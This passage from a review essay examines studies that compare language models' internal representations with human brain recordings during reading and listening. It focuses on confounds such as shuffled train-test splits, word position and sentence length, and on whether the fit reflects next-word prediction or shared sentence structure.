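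The largest GPT-2 did best overall, and the abstract says that the best models predict nearly 100% of the explainable variance in responses to sentences. But the explainable variance is a small part of the total. The ceiling, or perfect score, on the Pereira data is a correlation of 0.32, which corresponds to about 10% of the variance in the recordings. On the ECoG data, a perfect score corresponds to about 3% of the variance. On the stories, a score of 32% of the 0.20 ceiling is a correlation of 0.06, or less than half a percent of the variance.

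The study's main argument rests on differences between models. Models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44 across the three datasets. This correlation was significant in both fMRI datasets but not in the ECoG data. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. The last-layer hidden states of models that predicted the next word better also gave a better fit to self-paced reading times (a correlation of 0.67). Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that human language processing is optimised for prediction, which helps people work out the meaning of what they read or hear.

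Caucheteux and colleagues similarly say in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* that the match between models and brains depends primarily on the models' ability to predict future words. They suggest that this training goal is enough to produce brain-like computations.

In the 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues also tested the 43 models before training, with random weights, and the results fit this conclusion badly. The untrained version of the largest GPT-2 still averaged about 51% of the ceiling, and across models the untrained scores correlated with the trained ones at 0.74. A network with random weights has not learned to predict anything, so a shared goal of prediction cannot explain the untrained scores. Schrimpf and colleagues attribute these scores to the transformer's architecture, though later reanalyses of the same datasets suggest simpler causes.

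### A brain optimised for German

Antonello and Huth accept the correlation between next-word prediction and brain fit, which they replicated in their podcast listeners, but they object to the inference drawn from it. They took 97 sets of vectors from language models, translation models and programs for tasks such as labeling parts of speech. They measured how well each set predicted brain activity and how well it did on three other tests.

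| What the vectors predict | Correlation with brain fit |
|---|---|
| The next word | 0.85 |
| The other 96 sets of vectors | 0.86 |
| Vectors from an English-to-German translation model | 0.78 |

The 2021 study's reasoning, applied to the last row, would suggest that the brain's goal in listening to English is to translate it into German, yet none of the participants spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth instead propose that some vectors carry a wide variety of information about language. Such vectors work well for nearly every task, including predicting brain activity, and training a network to predict the next word happens to be a good way to produce them. The correlations can't distinguish this explanation from the original one, since 0.86 and 0.85 are not significantly different.

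They also compared layers within GPT-2. If the brain represents predictions of the next word, then the last layer, which predicts it best, should explain some brain activity that earlier layers don't. In the smallest GPT-2, the ninth of twelve layers fitted the brain best. To find out what the twelfth adds, Antonello and Huth fitted one regression to both layers and another to the ninth alone:

variance unique to layer 12 = *R*²(layers 9 and 12) − *R*²(layer 9)

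Adding the twelfth layer to the ninth made predictions slightly worse on average, because the extra predictors only increased overfitting. The study found no part of the cortex where the twelfth layer helped. The ninth layer, however, explained some variance that the twelfth did not.

A defender of prediction could reply that the brain anticipates meanings rather than exact words, in which case a middle layer might match brain activity better. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but say it must be stated more precisely before anyone can test it. They claim that fits of this kind don't support prediction in the brain, though they don't take their results as evidence against it. Based on the evidence from whole-model comparisons, their claim seems right.

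### Brain activity before the word begins

Timing might provide better evidence. If brain activity contains information about a word the person hasn't heard yet, the brain has presumably predicted it.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, analysed ECoG recordings from nine patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. To test how well people can predict the story, they first asked fifty other participants to guess each of its 5,113 words in turn. The participants were right 28% of the time on average, and the words they guessed most often were largely those to which GPT-2 gave high probabilities (a correlation of 0.79).

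Goldstein and colleagues predicted brain activity from GloVe vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. They fitted a separate regression for each moment from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. The fit was best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but was above chance as early as 800 milliseconds before. When GPT-2 guessed the wrong word, brain activity before the actual word began matched the wrong guess better than the actual word. They concluded that the brain, like GPT-2, continually predicts the next word.

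The same result could also arise without the brain predicting anything, because neighbouring words are related. When somebody hears "pine tree", the brain is still responding to "pine" just before "tree" begins. The two words often occur together and have related meanings, so the vector for "tree" contains some information about the previous word, and a regression can use it to predict the brain's response to "pine".

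Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. They first reproduced the effect in MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes. As in earlier work, the fit before the word was also better for predictable words. They then replaced the brain data with things that cannot predict upcoming words, such as the GloVe vectors of the words being spoken or the sound of the speech. Both effects appeared again. For example, the sounds before a word could be estimated from its vector, and more accurately when the word was predictable. They found the same in the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

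Goldstein and colleagues tried to rule out this problem in two ways, but Schönmann and colleagues found that neither works. The first was to give each word a random vector and remove every pair of words that occurred more than once. The random vectors still predicted the earlier sounds. The second was to subtract from each vector whatever the previous word's vector could predict. The resulting vectors no longer predicted one another, but they still predicted the earlier sounds. This is because the altered vector for "tree" still identifies the word, so the regression can relearn what tends to come before it.

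The result about GPT-2's wrong guesses has a similar weakness. GPT-2 bases its guess on the preceding words, so the guess will often be more closely related to them than an unexpected word is. Brain activity that reflected only the preceding words might therefore also match the guess better.

Another listening study, *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024), reached the same conclusion in a different way. It also found that the encoding model fit brain activity up to a second before the word began, and correlations between neighbouring vectors did not seem to explain this. But the representations the model picked up behaved differently over time before the word began than after, which one would not expect if the brain had activated the word's own representation early.

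None of this shows that the brain doesn't predict words, and Schönmann and colleagues think it probably does, based on other evidence. They suggest that a model's fit to brain activity before a word begins would be informative if it exceeded the fit that the speech alone can produce. It did not in their MEG data, but it might in less noisy recordings such as ECoG. In a commentary on their study, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) adds that encoding models remain correlational and that interventional experiments are needed.

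### How little of the vector the fit needs

Whether or not the fit depends on prediction, Paris and Finn (2026) found in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* that it depends on only a very small part of the hidden state. They used one fMRI dataset and two sets of recordings from electrodes on or in the brain. In all three, people listened to speech, in one case as part of a film.

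Their method starts with an ordinary ridge regression from all the numbers in the hidden state (**X**) to all the voxels or electrodes, with weights **W**. The predicted responses, **XW**, contain patterns that many electrodes share. The method finds the *k* strongest of these patterns, **V**ₖ, and keeps only the directions in the hidden state that produce them:

**A**ₖ = **WV**ₖ

A new regression then predicts brain activity from the *k* numbers in **XA**ₖ instead of the full vector. Paris and Finn increased *k* step by step to see when extra directions stopped improving the predictions.

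Between 1% and 3% of the original number of dimensions was enough to match the full fit. The average for the podcast recordings was 20 dimensions, whereas the smallest GPT-2 has 768. Matching the full fit with the directions along which the hidden states vary most usually took hundreds of dimensions. So the directions that predict brain activity are mostly not the ones that matter most inside the model, at least as measured by variance.

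In two of the three datasets, directions chosen without a person's data worked about as well for that person as directions chosen with it, so they are unlikely to be a result of overfitting. The directions carried over only partly from one dataset to another.

If every voxel rose and fell together, a single dimension would be enough to predict them all, however rich the brain's representations were, so the result doesn't show that the brain and the model share exactly 20 features. Paris and Finn accept that their low numbers may reflect coarse recordings. They also report the same low-dimensional pattern across all their models, which included a GPT-2 with random weights, so a network doesn't have to learn it.

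Another reason for caution is that these directions carried more information about the loudness of the speech than the same number of high-variance directions, although the models had received only a transcript. Presumably they contain linguistic features that correlate with loudness. The kinds of information that stood out were similar in the two electrode datasets (a correlation of 0.70) but unrelated in fMRI (about −0.1), so which part of a model "matches the brain" depends on how one measures the brain.

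### The language of the training text

Nearly all of this work uses English. Guo and colleagues compared fMRI recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Their most useful comparison is between Llama 2, trained on about 90% English text, and Baichuan2, a model of the same size and design trained on about 55% Chinese text. The table gives brain scores for these two models and for XLM-R, a smaller model trained on many languages.

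| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Llama 2's advantage in English therefore reflects its training text rather than a special relationship between English and the brain. (According to the abstract, Baichuan2 fitted English worst, but its fit for French is lower in the paper's results.) The conclusion rests largely on one pair of models, whose training texts may also differ in quality. Each language group was scanned at a different institution, and the noise ceiling only partly corrects for this.

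The finding doesn't settle the dispute over prediction. A model trained on little Chinese text predicts Chinese words badly and also lacks useful features for Chinese in general, so both sides would expect it to fit Chinese listeners' brain activity poorly.

Guo and colleagues also found that XLM-R's best layer was the 15th for English and French but the 18th for Chinese. The model's tokenizer splits Chinese words into 2.4 tokens on average and English words into 1.4, which could account for up to about 60% of the shift. Much of an apparent difference in how the brain processes two languages may therefore come from tokenization.

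### What the attention heads contribute

A hidden state combines information about a word with information from its context. In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the information from context. They used BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words, and fMRI recordings of 63 people listening to stories.

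Each of BERT's twelve layers has twelve separate attention operations, called heads. Each head weights the other words in its own way and produces 64 numbers, and the layer combines the output of all twelve heads to update the hidden state. Some heads have recognisable functions. For example, one in the eighth layer connects a verb to its direct object.

The outputs of the attention heads predicted activity in language areas about as well as the hidden states did, and in most areas better than traditional labels for parts of speech and grammatical relations. The head outputs predicted activity best around the seventh layer on average, while the hidden states did so in later layers. This makes sense because hidden states accumulate information from layer to layer, while a head's output contains only what that head adds.

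Kumar and colleagues examined attention heads individually and found that how far back in the text a head attends best explained which brain areas it predicted. In some areas, heads that carried more information about certain grammatical relations also predicted brain activity better. These results narrow down what the fit depends on more than a score for a whole layer can. But how far back a head attends is related to the grammar it captures, and the evidence is still a correlation across heads.

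### Model size and instruction tuning

The hidden states of larger models usually fit brain activity better. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, tested models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters on ECoG recordings of people listening to a podcast. The fit rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, levelled off at around 7 billion parameters, and fell for one model with 66 billion. The best-fitting layer was also earlier, relative to the model's depth, in larger models.

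A study of reading, *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* (2025), found a similar trend in the fMRI data of 50 people. It used attention weights instead of hidden states, so its predictors describe how strongly a model connects each pair of words. Before fitting, the researchers removed what they call trivial patterns from these weights, but the supplement also gives the scores without this step:

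| Model | Parameters | Trivial patterns removed | Original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Llama | 7 billion | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Llama | 13 billion | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Llama | 65 billion | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The original weights fit better at every size, but with them the advantage of the largest model over the smallest drops from 0.24 to 0.06. So the trivial patterns predict brain activity quite well, and most of the benefit of size appears only after removing them. Larger models also have more heads per layer (12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 64 in the largest Llama), which gives the regression more predictors.

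Instruction tuning made almost no difference to the fit. Two tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.50 and 0.49, against 0.50 for the original, and the scores for the 13-billion-parameter models were just as close. The same was true when the researchers predicted where readers' eyes jumped back to earlier words. Tuning changed the attention weights, but apparently not in ways that affect the fit.

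The supplement adds a test on 26 people listening to a Chinese audiobook. It reports that tuned and original models again did not differ, but its table lists a highly significant difference for the model with 70 billion parameters, where the original scored 0.199 and the tuned version 0.174.

### Why hidden states and surprisal can disagree

These trends are the opposite of those for surprisal, which fits reading times and fMRI data worse as models grow. Both patterns appear in the Pereira reading data. Lin and Schuler found that surprisal from larger models fitted these recordings worse, while *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) found that the final hidden states of larger models fitted them better.

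Part of the reason is that knowledge most readers lack makes a model's surprisal a worse predictor but has little effect on predictions from its hidden states. In the example of Elvis Presley's birthplace, a large model's surprisal for "Tupelo" is too low for most readers, and a regression cannot correct it because all words share a single slope. The hidden state for "Tupelo" probably still contains the information that the word is a name, is rare and refers to a city. The regression can give weight to those properties and ignore the model's knowledge of where Presley was born.

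Instruction tuning probably works in a similar way, changing a model's surprisals but leaving most of what it represents about a text intact.

The other part of the reason is that larger models have longer hidden states, which give the regression more predictors and so a greater chance that some will be useful. In the models that Lin and colleagues tested, the hidden states ranged from 768 to 9,216 numbers. They compared fully trained Pythia models with untrained copies of the same sizes, on three sets of reading times and two of fMRI recordings. In four of the five datasets, larger untrained models also fitted better than smaller ones, at every depth tested. The advantage of trained models over untrained ones shrank with size, and on most of the datasets it reached zero at a few billion parameters.

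If that is right, the results from hidden states and surprisal don't conflict. As a model grows, what it gains from training becomes less useful for predicting human responses, but its longer hidden-state vectors hide the decline.

The ECoG results are some evidence against this. When Hong and colleagues compressed the hidden states of all their models to the same length, every model's fit was much lower, but larger models still fitted better. However, they compared trained with untrained weights only for their smallest GPT-Neo model, so it is unknown whether the advantage of training would shrink in their recordings too. The two groups also used different kinds of brain data and different regressions. For now, a rising brain score is weak evidence that larger models are becoming more like people.

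### Choosing sentences to change the brain's response

A harder test is to use an encoding model to choose new sentences that should produce a particular brain response. Tuckute and colleagues did this in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024). They fitted an encoding model based on GPT-2 to fMRI responses to 1,000 varied sentences, training it to predict the overall strength of the language network's response. They then used it to select new sentences that should produce an especially strong or weak response. When new participants read these sentences in the scanner, their language networks responded as predicted.

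This test is more demanding than predicting held-out data from the same experiment, because the selected sentences are extreme and the participants are new. An encoding model that had only learned chance patterns in the original recordings would probably have failed. Guo and colleagues describe the result as causal evidence that models and brains share representational structure.

The experiment is causal in the sense that changing the sentence changed the response, but it leaves open whether the brain and GPT-2 share any structure. Tuckute and colleagues found that the strength of the response depends largely on how surprising and how well formed the sentence is. Any model that tracks those two properties could therefore choose sentences that produce the intended response, whatever else it represents. Because GPT-2 was used to predict only one overall level of activity per sentence, the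 experiment also can't show whether the model captured what the sentences meant.

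## How confounds inflate brain scores

Researchers test an encoding model on brain recordings left out of the fitting, so that chance patterns cannot raise its score. This only works if the left-out recordings are independent of the ones used for fitting. Recordings made a few seconds apart are not independent, but some influential brain scores came from models fitted and tested on recordings that close together.

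### Neighbouring scans

An fMRI image usually resembles the images taken just before and after it, which is called temporal autocorrelation. The slow blood response causes some of the resemblance, because each word affects several images. Scanner drift, head movements and changes in alertness can also last for many seconds, and they are unrelated to the text. If neighbouring values in a voxel correlate at 0.6 (a made-up figure), using each value to predict the next gives a correlation of 0.6 without any information about the words.

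In the Pereira dataset, participants read passages of three or four sentences, with a new sentence every eight seconds and one fMRI value per sentence. Suppose a participant gets drowsy during a four-sentence passage about bees, and the signal in one voxel is low for all four sentences. A researcher then assigns sentences to the fitting and test data at random (a shuffled split), and three of the bee sentences end up in the fitting data and one in the test data. GPT-2's hidden states for the four sentences are similar, because the sentences share a topic and the model receives the earlier ones as context. A regression fitted to the three sentences will therefore correctly predict a low signal for the fourth, so the participant's drowsiness raises the brain score.

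Shuffled splits expose nearly every test sentence to this leak. If 80% of the sentences go into the fitting data, the chance that all three neighbours of a test sentence are left out of it is about 0.2³, or 0.8%. A contiguous split avoids the leak by keeping each passage or story entirely in the fitting data or entirely in the test data.

Dividing by the noise ceiling doesn't correct for the leak, because the leak can raise the score without raising the ceiling. Schrimpf and colleagues computed the ceiling from other participants, who were probably not drowsy during the same passage.

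### A predictor with no language in it

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured the leak in the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. They built a set of predictors that records only which sentences were close together in time. This is a simplified version for two passages, A and B, with made-up weights:

| Sentence | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 |
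|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Replacing every word in both passages would leave these numbers unchanged. If A2 is in the test data while A1 and A3 are in the fitting data, the regression predicts roughly a blend of the signals for A1 and A3, because their rows overlap with A2's. If all of passage A is in the test data, the first three columns contain only zeros during fitting, so the regression can do no better than predict the average.

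With shuffled splits, these predictors beat GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, in both of the experiments that make up the Pereira dataset. Feghhi and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance explained by GPT-2 XL the no-language predictors could also explain. With *R*² as the share of variance explained in the test data, the formula is essentially:

share accounted for = 1 − [*R*²(both together) − *R*²(no-language predictors)] / *R*²(GPT-2 XL)

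Suppose GPT-2 XL explains 5% of the variance, the no-language predictors explain 6%, and both together explain 7%. GPT-2 XL then adds one percentage point to what the no-language predictors explain, so those predictors account for 1 − 1/5, or 80%, of the variance GPT-2 XL explains. The actual shares were 81.5% in the experiment with 384 sentences and 62.7% in the one with 243.

In the Fedorenko recordings, the share was 57%. The Blank data were affected most, with the no-language predictors explaining about 100 times as much variance as GPT-2 XL. This is probably because the scanner took an image every two seconds, so neighbouring images overlap heavily.

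Some of the shared variance may not be an artefact, because sentences in the same passage share a topic and the predictors will pick up some genuine responses to it. A shuffled split can't separate those responses from drowsiness or drift, which is the main reason not to use one.

Shuffling also changed which layers fitted best. In the Pereira data, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous splits. Across layers, the shuffled and contiguous scores correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. A study that used shuffled splits would therefore have been wrong about which layers best match brain activity.

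### Sentence length, position and single words

Feghhi and colleagues used contiguous splits for the rest of their analysis. They first examined untrained models, because Schrimpf and colleagues had found that the largest GPT-2 with random weights reached about half the ceiling.

The number of words in each Pereira sentence and the sentence's position in its passage explained this result. GPT-2 XL's hidden states reflect both before any training. The model adds a particular vector for each position in the text, so sentences at the same place in their passages get similar hidden states. A step in the first layer also shifts the average of the values from zero to slightly above zero. Adding up the hidden states of all the words in a sentence, as Feghhi and colleagues did, accumulates this small surplus, so the total reflects the sentence's length.

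Length and position accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained model explained in the larger experiment and 100% in the smaller one. Adding the untrained model to these two features gave no significant benefit in any voxel.

For the trained GPT-2 XL, Feghhi and colleagues added predictors step by step. The table gives the share of the model's explained variance that each set of predictors accounted for.

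| Predictors | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus one fixed vector per word | 81% | 90% |
| Plus word senses ("mouse" the animal or the device) | 86% | 93% |
| Plus grammatical structure | 90% | 98% |

The fixed vectors came from another transformer, and the researchers had replaced pronouns with the nouns they stood for. With GloVe vectors and the original pronouns, the shares were similar (85% and 90%), so the result doesn't depend on those choices. The grammatical predictors in the last row are not fully independent of GPT-2 XL, because they were averages of its hidden states over sentences with the same structure.

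Length and position are confounds in the usual sense, since a model can match them without processing language. A match based on word vectors is a real correspondence, because anyone who understands a sentence has to access the meanings of its words, but it is much less interesting than a shared way of combining words. The results suggest that the part of GPT-2 XL that goes beyond single words contributes little on these data. They don't show that the brain ignores context, because GPT-2 XL explained only 3% to 4% of the variance, and a few hundred sentences are not many for fitting a regression with 1,600 predictors, which puts the full hidden states at a disadvantage against a handful of simple features.

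### Forty-five models with whole passages held out

In April 2026 the same team (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues) published a larger study, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They tested 45 models, including 36 that Schrimpf and colleagues had also tested, on the same three datasets. The comparisons below leave out models that give a word the same vector in every context.

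| Question | Shuffled splits | Contiguous splits |
|---|---|---|
| Do better next-word predictors fit the brain better? | Significantly in 6 of 12 tests | In none |
| Do the same models do well on different datasets? | Significantly in all tests | In 1 of 9 |

The 2021 study's main evidence that the brain is optimised for prediction was the correlation between models' next-word prediction and their brain scores. In the study's own data, that correlation now reflects only a difference between fixed word vectors and all the other models.

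GPT-2's lead over other kinds of model, which depended partly on how researchers condense a sentence's tokens into one vector, also disappeared. Schrimpf and colleagues had used only the last token, which in the Pereira data is always a full stop. With this method, left-to-right models like GPT-2 scored significantly higher than bidirectional models in 51% of pairings, even with contiguous splits. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed all the tokens, the figure fell below 10%.

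Position and word count again accounted for more than 98% of the variance that an untrained GPT-2 XL explained, this time in all three datasets. For the trained model, they accounted for over 80% of the explained variance in the Fedorenko data and nearly all of it in the Blank data. In the Pereira data, position, word count and GloVe vectors together accounted for over 85%.

With two of the three ways of condensing tokens, GPT-2 XL still predicted brain activity in the Pereira data significantly better than the simple predictors did, but it improved predictions in only about 3% of voxels.

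Controlling for position may also remove brain activity related to comprehension. In the Fedorenko recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the researchers who collected the data interpreted the rise as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. If they are right, a regression that removes the effect of position also removes the signal of this process. This problem is less serious in the Blank data, where much of the predictable signal is a drift at the beginning of each story.

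An earlier version of the study, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, had a harsher title and abstract, which attributed "many impactful yet unreliable findings" to shuffled splits. The published abstract adds that many studies in the field avoid these pitfalls. The team's survey supports the softer wording. It found eight studies that used shuffled splits, nearly all on these three datasets, and only one of the eight stated this clearly. Only one of the 28 studies on other datasets used shuffled splits.

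Antonello and Huth, for example, held out continuous stretches of recording in their podcast study, so this objection does not apply to the strong correlation they found between next-word prediction and brain fit. Hadidi and colleagues describe the evidence from other datasets as mixed but leaning positive. The original demonstration fails, but the correlation may well hold in longer recordings of people listening to stories. Even then, as Antonello and Huth argued, it would not show that the brain predicts words.

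### L-PACT and its 146 comparisons

A stricter test produced an even more negative result. In May 2026, Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, introduced L-PACT, a procedure that calls a model aligned with the brain only if it passes four kinds of test:

- The model's hidden states must predict held-out brain activity better than simple features and better than the best of several deliberately damaged or random substitutes.
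- The pattern of results across electrodes or sensors must resemble the brain's own pattern more than any substitute's does.
- Removing one kind of information, such as surprisal, must selectively harm the predictions it should matter for.
- The match must be reasonably large compared with the agreement between brain recordings.

The final decision multiplies the results, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, together with separate checks against the substitutes and for replication:

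aligned = *g*₁ × *g*₂ × *g*₃ × *g*₄ × *c* × ρ

One failure makes the product zero. Jia applied the rule to 146 combinations of dataset, model, layer and linguistic property, and none passed.

The rule accounts for some of this. A real effect with a 70% chance of passing each of six independent tests would pass all six only 12% of the time. It is also hard for a model to beat the best of several substitutes, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck, as when researchers pick a model's best layer. Jia used up to eight kinds of substitute, including random numbers with the same autocorrelation, hidden states shifted in time, and hidden states computed with the context reset at every sentence. Some substitutes also keep a good deal of real linguistic information, so, as Jia acknowledges, they can absorb genuine language-related signal.

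The data and models also limit the conclusion. Jia reanalysed processed data from earlier projects in which people listened to speech or watched films, and 134 of the 146 comparisons came from a single MEG dataset. The six models were small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

A follow-up in June, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026), makes the result easier to interpret by separately counting the comparisons in which a model predicted brain activity better than the controls did. It used eight models and again ran several kinds of test. Models beat the controls in 67 of 432 comparisons, all in the two datasets recorded with electrodes in or on the brain. But averaged over participants, the raw correlations were 0.006, 0.000 and 0.003 in the three datasets, none clearly different from zero.

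With raw scores this low, there was hardly any fit for a confound to explain. Hong and colleagues had obtained clear fits from podcast listeners with ECoG, so the more likely problem is that Jia's analysis was not very sensitive. Jia did check that it could detect a strong artificial signal, but the check for the brain's response to word onsets in the film recordings succeeded in only 5 of 30 cases for the first 100 milliseconds. A method that often misses word onsets is a poor test of whether subtler linguistic signals exist. L-PACT is useful as a list of claims that a single brain score can't support, but zero passes out of 146 is weak evidence about language models in general.

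### Models trained on proteins and computer code

If brain scores came entirely from position, length and leaks, a model's training data shouldn't affect them. Parra tested this in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (NeurIPS workshop, 2025) using three transformers trained on protein sequences. On the smaller Pereira experiment, these models had brain scores of at most 0.03, while models trained on text scored between 0.23 and 0.65. Parra concluded that the match with brain activity depends on exposure to human language.

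This reply is weaker than it looks. Parra divided the sentences into five parts but doesn't say whether sentences from the same passage stayed together. If they didn't, leakage would have helped the text models much more than the protein models, because text models give sentences on the same topic similar vectors. A model built for amino acids probably can't distinguish most English words, so its vectors for the bee sentences would have little in common beyond what comes from spelling. The protein models could then score near zero even if much of the text models' advantage came from leakage.

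Parra also found that removing information about word position lowered brain scores by up to 0.4, and took this drop as evidence that sentence structure matters. But the drop is equally consistent with Feghhi and colleagues' earlier argument that position signals inflate the scores.

A second study, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026), avoids most of these problems. Parra trained 25 copies of the smallest GPT-2 design, five each on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code. All the models used the same tokenizer, which could handle English. Parra kept each passage and story whole when splitting the data, and averaged over all twelve layers instead of picking the best. The table gives the raw correlations.

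| Brain data | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Tuckute, 1,000 sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Blank, stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Fedorenko, word by word | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Models trained on English scored significantly higher than models trained on code in the Pereira and Tuckute data, but not in the Blank and Fedorenko data. Models trained on code scored close to models with random weights, so a positive score for a code model is not evidence that it learned anything relevant to language.

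This is the best evidence so far that part of the fit comes from learning English, even when the data are properly split. But models with random weights still reached about half of the English-trained models' correlation in the Pereira data and more than four-fifths in the Tuckute data. With only three random networks for comparison, the gain over random weights was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The regressions also left out sentence length and position, which an English-trained model might encode better than a random one.

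It is less clear what the English models learned. Parra retrained some of them on stories in which every noun, verb or other content word was replaced by a made-up word, with the same replacement used each time. These models fitted the Pereira data about as well as the ones trained on normal stories (0.115 against 0.107, averaged over three layers). Training on scrambled word order didn't detectably reduce the fit either. The advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on having seen the content words that participants read, which is surprising if the match is mainly about word meaning.

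In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at modelling language. Tested on more than 200 language tasks, these models did substantially worse than matched models that fitted the brain well. Merlin and Toneva conclude that whatever produces the fit matters for language ability. But a confound in a brain score can still be useful to a model. Without word position, for example, a model would struggle with many tasks.

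### Controls for a new study

A credible study needs to hold out whole passages or stories, and preferably more than that. *LITcoder* (2025), a paper on a software library for building encoding models, reports that shuffled splits also inflated scores on two widely used sets of brain recordings from people listening to stories. Contiguous splits reduced the inflation, and trimming the data at the boundaries reduced it further. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) recommends leaving a gap between fitting and test data that is longer than the autocorrelation, and filtering the two sets separately. A filter that removes slow drift combines each value with those around it, so filtering before the split can carry information across the boundary.

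The comparison also needs a baseline that includes position, word rate and fixed word vectors, just as reading-time researchers control for word length and frequency before attributing an effect to surprisal. The baseline should have its own ridge penalty, because a single penalty strong enough to control 1,600 hidden-state values may shrink the weights of a few position predictors so much that they look useless.

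Researchers should run several untrained copies of each model through the same analysis and report how much training adds to the brain score. They should also compare ways of pooling tokens, and choose the layer on data they don't use for the final score.

Dividing by the noise ceiling can also inflate a brain score, because many ceiling estimates are only lower bounds. Suppose the raw correlation is 0.20 and the ceiling is known to be at least 0.25. Dividing 0.20 by 0.25 gives 0.80, but the true ceiling could be as high as 1, so the normalized score could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80.

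None of these steps replaces a test on new people and new sentences, like the one Tuckute and colleagues ran with sentences chosen using GPT-2. The new participants' data isn't used in the fitting, so effects such as their drowsiness cannot leak into it.

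## Do models and brains represent sentence meaning alike?

"The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther punched the tiger" contain the same words but describe different events. A sentence's meaning comes partly from its individual words (lexical meaning) and partly from how they combine (structural meaning). Structural meaning includes who did what to whom. Linguists describe this with semantic roles, such as the agent, who acts, and the patient, who is acted upon.

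Fixed word vectors, which don't represent sentence structure, account for most of what GPT-2 XL explains in the Pereira recordings. This may be because models and brains have little in common beyond word meanings, or because the sentences in that dataset were poorly suited to showing the effects of structure.

### What the words give away

In most ordinary sentences, people can tell who did what from the words alone. Given "dog", "bone" and "chewed" in any order, readers will assume that the dog did the chewing. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how often this happens. They took the subject, verb and object from real English and Russian sentences, removed the grammatical endings, shuffled the words and asked people which noun was the agent. People were right about 89% of the time in English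 and 87% in Russian. A neural network given a similar task in 30 languages had a median accuracy of 87%.

The researchers conclude that people need word order or other grammatical cues to identify the agent in at most 10–15% of natural sentences. They tested only three words at a time, and a long sentence contains many other relations that are harder to guess. But they also left out pronouns and the surrounding text, both of which would have made guessing easier.

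If the same share held for the 627 Pereira sentences, only about 60 to 95 of them would distinguish a model that tracks roles from one that ignores word order. With recordings this noisy, the two models could easily get the same brain score.

### Scrambling the model's input

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, examined which part of a sentence the fit depends on. They fitted a regression from GPT-2 XL's hidden states to the brain responses of the ten Pereira readers. They then gave GPT-2 XL altered versions of the held-out sentences and used the resulting hidden states to predict the responses to the originals. For example, "it is in every beekeeper's interest to conserve local plants that produce pollen" became "it beekeeper's interest plants pollen" when they kept only its nouns and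 pronouns.

| What GPT-2 XL received | Correlation with brain data | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 | |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 | 8% |
| All words in reverse order | 0.27 | 24% |
| Content words only | 0.28 | 20% |
| Nouns only | 0.21 | 42% |
| Function words only ("in every to that") | 0.06 | 83% |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 | 11% |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 | 68% |
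| Random words | 0.03 | about 90% |

Reversing a sentence's word order reduced the model's fit to brain responses much less than removing all but the function words. Another sentence on the same topic predicted the brain response poorly, so the fit depends on more than the general topic.

An altered sentence might also predict brain activity poorly only because the regression was not fitted to similar sentences. Kauf and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the same alterations in both the fitting and the test data. They also ran both versions without giving GPT-2 XL the earlier sentences of the passage. The pattern across alterations was similar in all four designs, with an average correlation of 0.84 between designs.

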